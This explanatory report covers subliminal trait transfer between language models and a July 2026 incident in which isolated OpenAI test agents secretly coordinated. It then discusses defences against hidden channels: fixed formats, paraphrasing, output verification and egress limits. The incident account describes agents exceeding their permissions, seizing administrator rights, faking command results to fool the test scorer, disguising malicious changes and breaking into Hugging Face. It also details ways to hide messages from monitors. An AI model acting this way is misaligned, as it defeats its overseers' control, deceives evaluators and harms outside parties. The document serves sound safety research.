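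Whatever the mechanism, the link between numbers and animals probably doesn't depend on meaning that a reader could understand. If it did, random noise in the model's weights should weaken it. When Hadley and Gultepe added such noise to both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

### Transfer between different models

In the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested which kinds of similarity between teacher and student matter for this transfer. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and their median gain in percentage points.

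| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first five rows compare versions of Pythia, and the last compares Pythia with OLMo. Nothing on the list has to match for some transfer to occur, but transfer is far weaker when the models differ. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker rows because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. However, one student gained 61 points from a teacher with different initial weights and a different data order, so a developer can't treat a different starting model as a complete barrier.

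Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found a more specific condition for transfer in digit-recognising networks. Transfer still occurred when the student had new internal layers or even a different architecture, as long as its output layers matched the teacher's. When the output layer for digits did not match, the student performed no better than chance. They expect something similar in language models but have not tested it.

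Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing on a favourable view of Catholicism, Stalin or Ronald Reagan through text that looks normal. The text can still hint at the preference. For example, when asked to describe an ideal job, the teacher model that admired Stalin answered "Director of strategic planning". Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often identify the preference in data of this kind. A better filter might therefore stop this sort of transfer, but number lists have no meaning for a filter to detect.

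### Failures to reproduce the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters. In their tests, it was weak with very small and very large adapters, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and never appeared in Llama 3.1.

Later studies contradict much of this. Feng and colleagues attributed the weak results with small adapters to training every adapter at the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. When they tuned the rate for each adapter, the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists also transferred it strongly. Hadley and Gultepe got preferences of almost 100 per cent in Llama 3.1.

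Whether the trait appears can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with the model's standard opening instruction. The student named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers with that instruction and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. An auditor who tests a student without the instruction used in training could easily miss the trait. A clean result with one training method also does not show that the data is safe with another. Feng and colleagues measured rates of 3 per cent and 87 per cent after training on the same lists with different methods.

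### Looking for the trait before and after training

Because reading the data doesn't reveal the trait, researchers have turned to the models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method of searching for prompts that can reveal the effect before anyone trains a student. Hadley and Gultepe examined how training on the data would change the original model's weights. They found some sign of the trait when they had altered the teacher internally, but not when they had only given it an instruction.

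The trait is easier to find after training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified it from a single student's weights in nearly every case. This helps a developer who can inspect the weights, but not a customer who can only send the student questions.

Prevention is less certain. One method keeps the student close to the original model early in training, then gradually loosens this constraint. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces the transfer of preferences in language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment the method lowered the student's accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another method, which adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples, but the developer must already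 know what the trait is.

### What kind of breach this is

The training data are a permitted flow from teacher to student. Stopping it stops the transfer, so by Rushby's wire-cutting test the leak is within that flow. A kernel between the two models and the filter, whose rule was to pass only numbers, could both have worked perfectly. The developer's mistake was to assume that a student cannot acquire a trait from data that contain no sign of it.

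"Covert channel" is a poor label for this transfer because the data travel by a route meant for communication, and a search for forgotten shared resources would find nothing new. The teacher model also does not choose signals for a receiving program, as a Trojan horse would.

Steganography fits better in one way, since innocent-looking data get past an inspector and the shared starting model serves partly as a secret key. But no one has chosen a message or tried to disguise it. A careful hider tries to make Cachin's D zero, whereas the teacher's numbers must differ statistically from those of an uninstructed copy, or they could not affect the student differently. An inspector with such a copy and enough lists of numbers could in principle detect the difference, but that would not identify the trait. Numbers from a teacher that a developer had deliberately improved would probably differ from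 the original's as well.

A side channel is the closest match because it needs no deliberate sender. However, a side channel normally reveals a secret to an observer. Here the student model instead acquires the teacher's preference for owls, which damages the student's integrity rather than the teacher's confidentiality.

Capacity is also a misleading measure here. Picking one of 16 animals takes 4 bits, and a typical set of 10,000 lists contains up to 100,000 numbers, so the trait needs only about one bit per 25,000 numbers. A capacity limit low enough to block the trait would also block the data. So few bits can be enough because the student model already has a representation of owls, and training only has to shift its preference toward them.

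The transfer is therefore best described as a side channel inside a permitted flow that harms integrity, but only if nobody intends it. Nief and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the effect to plant behaviour in somebody else's model, which would make the attacker a sender in the full steganographic sense. The lists of numbers could be identical whether or not the transfer was intended, so an investigator would have to find out who set up the teacher and why.

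## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which isolated agents exchanged messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but hundreds of them planned the attack together by leaving each other messages.

Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct what happened. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For this report, METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

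According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gives no count of either. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI meant to isolate

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off workspace with no direct access to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the containers reach Artifactory, an internal package repository that fetches packages from outside and caches them. The agents all shared one instance of Artifactory.

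METR states that OpenAI meant the agents to be "fully isolated from one another". OpenAI's report describes separate containers for each run, but the risks it lists are uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and network activity that nobody could trace to a model, not messages between agents. A summary on OpenAI's website calls the channels "unauthorized", but neither report quotes a rule against agents communicating through the repository.

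The isolation was incomplete even before any agent sent a message. According to METR, an agent could see which packages others were installing because the cache was shared. This was a side channel, since the other agents were only installing software, and it let an agent learn that others were present.

The 2007 profile assumes that programs are trustworthy. That assumption fit these agents poorly because OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards to measure what they could do.

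### Messages in the names of folders

Agents had been using the repository this way since 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note there asking for somebody to upload a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI says they did this with login details it had given all of them, "without exploiting a vulnerability".

In early July, heavy traffic from agents brought the repository down. OpenAI found that agents had also gained administrator rights over it. The company withdrew the shared login details, blocked some kinds of request and rebuilt the repository, which erased the old messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

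By the next day the agents had a new message board. They could still create folders in the cache and list the folders that others had created, so they wrote their messages as folder names. According to METR, the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough for this.

The reports appear to disagree about when the board began. OpenAI gives 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. METR also says that, about seven hours before posting that message, the same agent had discovered it could create folders. OpenAI may be counting that agent's first test folder.

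The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many had the same problem. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Agents chose names, addressed messages to each other and assigned tasks. Some left scripts running that continued to report to the board after the agents had stopped. Most aimed to fool the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

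Files took up most of the space. A folder name is short, so agents split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. METR identified 972,978 such entries from the week of the incident. Suppose each carried only 100 characters of data, fewer than in either of the two examples METR prints, drawn from an alphabet of 64. Each character is then worth 6 bits. The board's main period of use, from 23:00 on 8 July to the end of 13 July, lasted about 435,600 seconds, so the average rate was

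972,978 × 600 / 435,600 ≈ 1,340 bits per second.

That is 13 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high-bandwidth channel, and somewhat faster than the memory-bus channel on the VAX. The figure is an average of actual use, so the channel's capacity was presumably higher.

### Who was reading the board

Neither report describes any filter between the agents and the board. OpenAI monitored some models' chains of thought, but says this work had focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research tests like this one. The company does not explicitly say that no monitor read the messages. METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

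People did come across the boards, as OpenAI's chronology shows.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the first board and reaching the internet | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
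| 4–6 July | The repository failed, and responders found that agents had taken it over | OpenAI rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the repository | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

The main board therefore operated for about eleven days. Network scanning, a breakdown and account activity triggered the alerts, none of which required anybody to read a message. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise in early July that the board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. That seems fair, particularly of 27 June, when responders had correctly identified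 the board but let the run continue.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found no agents that tried to tell a human about the misconduct, and between three and six that considered it.

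OpenAI claims the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

### Whether the messages were disguised

Most of the messages were in abbreviated English. Agents started them all with the same two letters, apparently so that the messages would come first when another agent listed the cache. This suggests that the agents weren't trying to hide them.

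The messages were still hard for people to follow. METR found that agents often immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Dineen and colleagues had seen something similar when fresh copies of Sol matched secrets to sentences about the weather in the same way. Those sentences looked innocent, but anyone who opened the cache would have seen that agents were writing to each other.

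The files are a less clear case. Most were compressed, and METR could reconstruct 4,489 of the 5,855 it identified. Of these, 28 were in a format that an encryption tool produces. METR does not say what they contained or whom the agents wanted to stop from reading them. Even these 28 are not steganography, because Simmons's warden would have stopped them on sight.

The investigation could not rule out disguised messages elsewhere. That part of the cache held about 20 million entries, and METR worked with the 1.2 million that began with the two letters. With help from an OpenAI researcher, it checked the rest, partly by sampling, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, though a well-disguised message would not have looked like communication. METR also left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and acknowledges that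 it might not have noticed if they had misled it.

The agents had little reason to hide messages on a board that nobody seemed to be checking. They focused on deceiving the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked some of the recorded results of their own commands, all in small and obvious tests, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither report explains whether they do.

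Agents did disguise some of what they sent to Hugging Face. For example, they attached harmless descriptions to malicious changes, and one planned to alter a file so that an automatic scanner would not recognise the stolen credential inside it. Trying to hide content from inspection in this way is closer to steganography than anything METR found on the board.

### Three ways to classify the board

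The board fits the Orange Book's definition of a covert storage channel if the messages violated the security policy, because a folder name is a stored value that one agent wrote and another read. It arguably also meets Lampson's stricter test of a channel not intended for information transfer at all, because folder names in a package cache exist to organise software. A routine search for shared resources would have listed the folder names as something every agent could read and modify.

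This reading assumes there was a policy to violate. The definition applies if OpenAI had a rule that agents must not communicate, but less clearly if the engineers only expected the agents to be isolated. The 2007 profile would class the board as a flaw rather than a covert channel, because the agents could create and list folders directly.

Another board, which agents had started about five hours before the main one, is a better example of a covert storage channel. The agents put messages into the names of pages they asked the repository to fetch, and the repository kept the names. They appeared only to be requesting pages, but the requests also stored their messages as a side effect. Removing permission to create folders would not have closed this channel.

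The incident can be seen as an ordinary access-control failure because agents had a permission they should not have had. An agent that installs software does not need to create folders that every other agent can see, and an administrator could have given each run its own repository. But no check on the main board's messages malfunctioned. The repository worked as configured, and METR understands that its makers did not design it to keep users apart. Agents did defeat the access controls when they took administrator rights in June and again on 13 July, but they did not need those rights to post messages.

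The board could also count as an open channel that nobody had declared. Anyone with access to the cache could read it, and OpenAI's staff had seen its predecessor. OpenAI had deliberately connected every agent to the repository in both directions. If permitted flows can be chained, as in the seL4 proof, those connections permitted the messages, and isolation would have required the repository to act as a guard, a role it was never built for. But "open" suggests that OpenAI had accepted the flow, and the people in charge did not know about it.

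The last reading fits the main board best, and the excess permission explains how it came about. In its chain of thought, one agent called the cache "a covert mailbox among agents", and a literal reading of the Orange Book might support that description. But "covert channel" suggests a leak that takes skill to find and may be impractical to remove. This one was in plain view, and OpenAI could remove it. After the incident, OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the repository and later removed the repository from that research environment.

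### A shared place to write

The agents could coordinate because they could post to a board that the others could read. For instance, agents nearly out of time volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own scores, and the results stayed on the board for others to use. METR judges that together the agents reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

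Erasing the first board did not help for long, because the rebuilt repository was still shared and agents could still write to it. The agents behind the July attack had also trained while the first board existed. In one of the training runs that produced their model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. A model with that habit is likely to try whatever shared storage it finds.

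The agents had reached the internet through the repository, so separate repositories with no route outside would probably have prevented most of the exchange. Closing the repository once the agents were on the internet might not have been enough, because some exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets.

The incident is weak evidence about steganography, because nobody was blocking messages on OpenAI's board and the agents could communicate in plain words. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Sol hid information in ordinary sentences when a monitor blocked plain disclosures. Neither report tried to establish whether the agents on the board would have started disguising their messages if a filter had been reading them.

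## Narrowing the output channel with fixed formats, paraphrasing and rate limits

The agents in the July incident could write almost anything on their message board. An operator who has to let some messages through can still limit how much information each one carries, which leaves little room for a hidden message even if nobody can recognise one.

### Forms with a few boxes

Suppose the ship's supply request becomes a form with one box, where the Secret partition enters one of eight standard orders. Whatever code a Trojan horse uses, the choice can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The guard only has to reject anything that isn't one of the eight orders, so it doesn't need information about what ordinary requests look like, which Cachin's test would require.

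At one form a day, with 3 bits in the box, a 64-bit key leaks in 22 days. If the Trojan horse can also choose the minute at which it sends the form, its 1,440 options a day carry another log₂ 1,440 ≈ 10.5 bits. That is more than three times what the box can hold, and the key leaks in five days. If ten departments each have their own form and the Trojan horse chooses the order in which they are sent, the order can carry log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits, on top of the 30 bits in the boxes.

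The guard can remove both extras by holding the forms until noon and sending them in alphabetical order of department. If a form is missing, the guard can send one of the eight orders by default, so that silence doesn't become a ninth option.

These rules make the form less useful. An urgent request for medicine made at one in the afternoon waits 23 hours, and the crew cannot ask for anything outside the eight orders. The 3-bit limit applies to legitimate as well as hidden information. To remove only the hidden part, the guard would have to work out the correct order itself from the ship's stores, as Lampson wanted the customer to work out the bill.

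A language model that sorts complaints into eight categories can work within such a format. One that drafts letters cannot.

### Altering what the reader does not need

The warden in Simmons's prison story reads letters and decides whether to stop them. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* calls this sort of warden passive because it only monitors the traffic. An active warden changes the messages.

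In 2002, Fisk and colleagues described an active warden for a network firewall in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. Researchers had discussed active wardens for nearly two decades, but nobody had published a working one that could stop steganography in network traffic. The design relied on "minimal requisite fidelity", a degree of accuracy that users will still accept but that is too low for a covert message to survive. A Los Alamos National Laboratory team working on the same approach proposed sending all traffic through such wardens, which would preserve the open message and alter anything extraneous or ambiguous.

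For example, if the supply request is for 1 to 64 sacks of flour, the number can carry 6 bits. A guard that rounds it up to the next multiple of eight leaves eight possible values, or 3 bits, and the ship receives at most seven extra sacks. If the guard also lists the items alphabetically, the clerk ashore loses nothing.

Fisk and colleagues focused on network protocols, whose specifications define what each part of a message means. A warden can therefore identify the parts the receiving computer will ignore and reset them. They contrasted protocols with images, where how much detail a viewer needs is a matter of judgement. Prose has the same difficulty, because no specification lists the words a reader could do without.

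If a warden's rules never change, the two parties can look for whatever the rules don't cover. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) describes fixed rules as ineffective against parties who adapt. Changing the rules periodically helps but doesn't account for current traffic, so the paper proposes choosing rules based on the traffic the warden observes.

The warden has an advantage if the two parties don't yet share a secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, showed that the number of errors the warden must introduce to wreck such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover. If the parties spread their message over a text 100 times as long, the warden needs only about ten times as many errors. A longer text therefore makes the message easier to disrupt, because the warden has to alter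 a smaller share of it.

### Paraphrasing a model's answers

For prose, an active warden can be a second language model that paraphrases each answer. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measures how much hidden information survives paraphrasing.

Researchers wrote programs that hid messages in answers to everyday instructions and mathematics questions. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers, and another program tried to recover the messages. The hiding programs could call language models without limit, which probably made them better at hiding messages than any model of the time would have been on its own. In most of the tests, the paraphraser was weaker than the model that wrote the answers. A paraphraser that could read the hidden messages might also preserve them.

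Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Without any defence, the ceiling is the entropy of the answer, which averaged 783 bits for one model's answers to the everyday instructions.

The result depended on certain conditions. The better paraphraser saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. Some crude methods still got long messages through, because the paraphraser sometimes failed to notice them. Suppose a message has n bits, and the paraphraser and the receiver each spot such messages a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average leak is about

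n × q × (1 − q),

which comes to 7.5 bits per answer if n is 30 and q is 0.5. Roger and Greenblatt therefore also penalised answers that looked suspicious. Even then, one method got an average of 2 bits through.

The paraphrased mathematics answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. For everyday instructions, quality fell by 8 per cent, measured by how often another model rated the answer above a reference answer. Paraphrasing GPT-4's answers this way added about 5 per cent to the cost, at 2023 prices, and 50 per cent to the waiting time.

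At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 128-bit encryption key needs about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly two dozen replies of 300 words. A service that emits one gigabyte of text a day would leak

1,000,000 × 3 / 86,400 ≈ 35 bits per second.

That is enough for a key every four seconds, and far above the 1 bit per second usually acceptable under the Orange Book. Roger and Greenblatt wanted to prevent a different danger, a model reasoning in hidden form, and a few bits per page are of little use for such reasoning.

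The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte was measured against six schemes, and nobody has proved that other schemes cannot exceed it. Roger and Greenblatt left out methods that exploit the weaknesses of a specific paraphraser. Yan and colleagues report that designers of hiding methods have since focused more on making hidden messages survive changes to the text.

An average also hides rare but complete leaks. Roger and Greenblatt counted how often a whole message arrived intact and treated every other attempt as a total loss. If a 30-bit message arrives intact in one answer out of 20, their formula gives only about 1.2 bits per answer. But a sender who repeats the message in 60 answers has a 95 per cent chance of getting the whole message through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The receiver only has to recognise the intact copy.

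Paraphrasing works badly where the details matter. If an answer illustrates an idea with an unusual example, a weaker model may fail to produce another. A large prime number in cryptographic software could carry a message, and the paraphraser might identify that risk but be unable to supply a different prime. In program code, it may not be able to determine whether two steps can safely be swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising such choices, for instance by requiring the standard example or a strict coding style, which would bring back some of the restrictions of a fixed form.

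No comparable measurement with current models has turned up. The closest later evidence comes from games run by Dineen and colleagues, where rewording every summary delayed the agents in forming a channel but did not prevent it. A faithful paraphrase keeps the facts, so it also keeps any signal in which facts were chosen. Anwar and colleagues similarly point out that Anthropic's test for encoded reasoning cannot detect a message that survives rewording.

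### Rerunning the model to check its word choices

Output verification checks whether the software picked the words it should have, without changing the replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent the theft of a model's weights in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The attacker they consider controls the server that runs the model and hides the weights, piece by piece, in the replies to customers.

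The operator logs each prompt and reply with its seed, the starting value that fixes the random choice of tokens. A separate, trusted computer then takes a random sample of these records. For each one, it feeds the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position without regenerating the reply, and checks whether the seed would have led to the same tokens.

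The attacker's only room comes from the slight differences between computers' calculations. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, these could change the choice at about 2 per cent of tokens. If two tokens are acceptable at each of those points, an attacker can hide about

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token,

whereas a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits.

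More generally, the limit for a reply is the sum, over all positions, of the logarithm of the number of tokens the check would accept at that position. This limit applies to every code that passes the check, like the limit on a form and unlike the paraphrasing figure.

Rinberg and colleagues report that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, they reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. With that reduction, a one-terabyte model that could have leaked in about a day through a service sending out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days to leak.

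The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. The difference matters because the check judges each token separately. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent per token would flag about 5 per cent of innocent 500-token replies, while a rate of 1 per cent would flag about 99 per cent.

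Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. The rule raised a false alarm on 98 to 100 per cent of sequences of 250 innocent replies, and it missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed. Warr also worked on the earlier study.

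Their replacement keeps a running score, E, which starts at 1. After each reply, the operator multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of a certain size and 0 if it doesn't. The operator first estimates q, an upper limit on how often innocent replies contain such a mismatch. λ sets how strongly each reply changes the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a reply without one halves it. If a tenth of innocent replies contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow.

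The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 chance that the estimate of q is bad, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. The full test averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch. The guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the traffic used for the estimate, so the operator may have to start again if the software or customers' habits change.

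In tests on four models, no innocent sequence raised an alarm. The new method caught every attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. On one model it also caught attackers who knew the seed at 0.026 bits per token, but on another they sent 0.030 bits per token for 250 replies without raising an alarm. At that test's average reply length of about 280 tokens, that rate is enough to leak a 128-bit key in around 15 replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of a whole model but does not protect small secrets.

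Verification also depends on conditions outside the text. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channel, such as the timing of replies, and cannot tamper with the log or the checking computer. Verification further requires that the attacker cannot predict which replies the operator will check.

The method does not protect against a model that hides messages itself, because a correct rerun of that model would pick the same words. The summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in Dineen and colleagues' games would have passed the check. Paraphrasing might disrupt the messages hidden in them, so an operator worried about both the server and the model would need both defences.

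### Limits on outgoing data

An operator can also limit the total amount of data that leaves the computers holding a model. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. These controls restrict the rate of outgoing traffic and let security systems block unusual flows. Because a model's weights are large, a thief has to move a lot of data at once or take a long time to steal them.

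Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the computers that hold them normally send out one gigabyte of text a day. A daily limit of two gigabytes leaves room for busy days. A thief who used all of the spare gigabyte would need 1,000 days to send out the weights, even without hiding them in ordinary text. Using the full two gigabytes would halve the time, but customers would stop getting replies and somebody would notice. A limit works much less well for a service that already sends out a terabyte a day, since any workable limit would let the weights through in about a day. Such a service also has to check what the text contains.

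In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic called the control experimental and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's description of the control gives no rate, and the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders therefore cannot do the arithmetic for the real system.

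After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described security measures that limit what its AI systems can access or affect. It was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures restrict where an agent can send data. In July, that would have mattered more than a limit on how much it can send, because the agents' plans were tiny compared with a model's weights.

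### When the secret is one bit

How well a capacity limit protects a secret depends on the secret's size. The table shows how much output a sender needs under three of the limits above if it can use all the capacity.

| Limit | One bit | 128-bit key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-value box per form | 1 form | 43 forms | 2.7 trillion forms |
| 3 bits per kilobyte | 333 bytes | 43 kilobytes | 2,700 terabytes |
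| 0.030 bits per token | 33 tokens | About 4,200 tokens | About 260 trillion tokens |

Even a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take seven years to leak the model at 3 bits per kilobyte. But a short paragraph is enough to leak a single bit under any of the three limits.

Schroeder de Witt's objection to counting bits is strongest here. Two agents that share a plan from earlier work need only a one-bit signal to act, so limiting the channel between them doesn't limit what they do next. An operator can reduce the harm by restricting the receiver, for example by requiring a person to approve its most dangerous actions.

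A low capacity does help if the secret expires before the signal becomes reliable. Suppose the supply request offers only two orders, and the guard replaces nine requests in ten with a random choice between them. The accomplice then misreads the signal 45 per cent of the time, and the capacity falls to about 0.007 bits per request. If the Trojan horse repeated the same signal every day, the accomplice would need about 540 requests, or a year and a half, to be 99 per cent sure of it, and the ship would have sailed by then. But the clerk ashore would also get the wrong order 45 per cent of the time. The guard can add noise without harming the reader only in the parts of a message that the reader doesn't need, and a Trojan horse can put its signal in the other parts.

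Delay works better for this secret. If the guard holds every request for 24 hours, the news that the ship sails tonight arrives after the ship has left, no matter how many bits the request can carry. But a day's delay does little to protect a key that stays in use for a month.

To keep even one bit from leaking, the system must send a message that doesn't depend on the secret at all. For example, an Unclassified program with no access to the sailing orders could fill in the form and send it at the same time every day. The ship then couldn't order extra food before a long voyage, because the request would reveal that it was about to leave.
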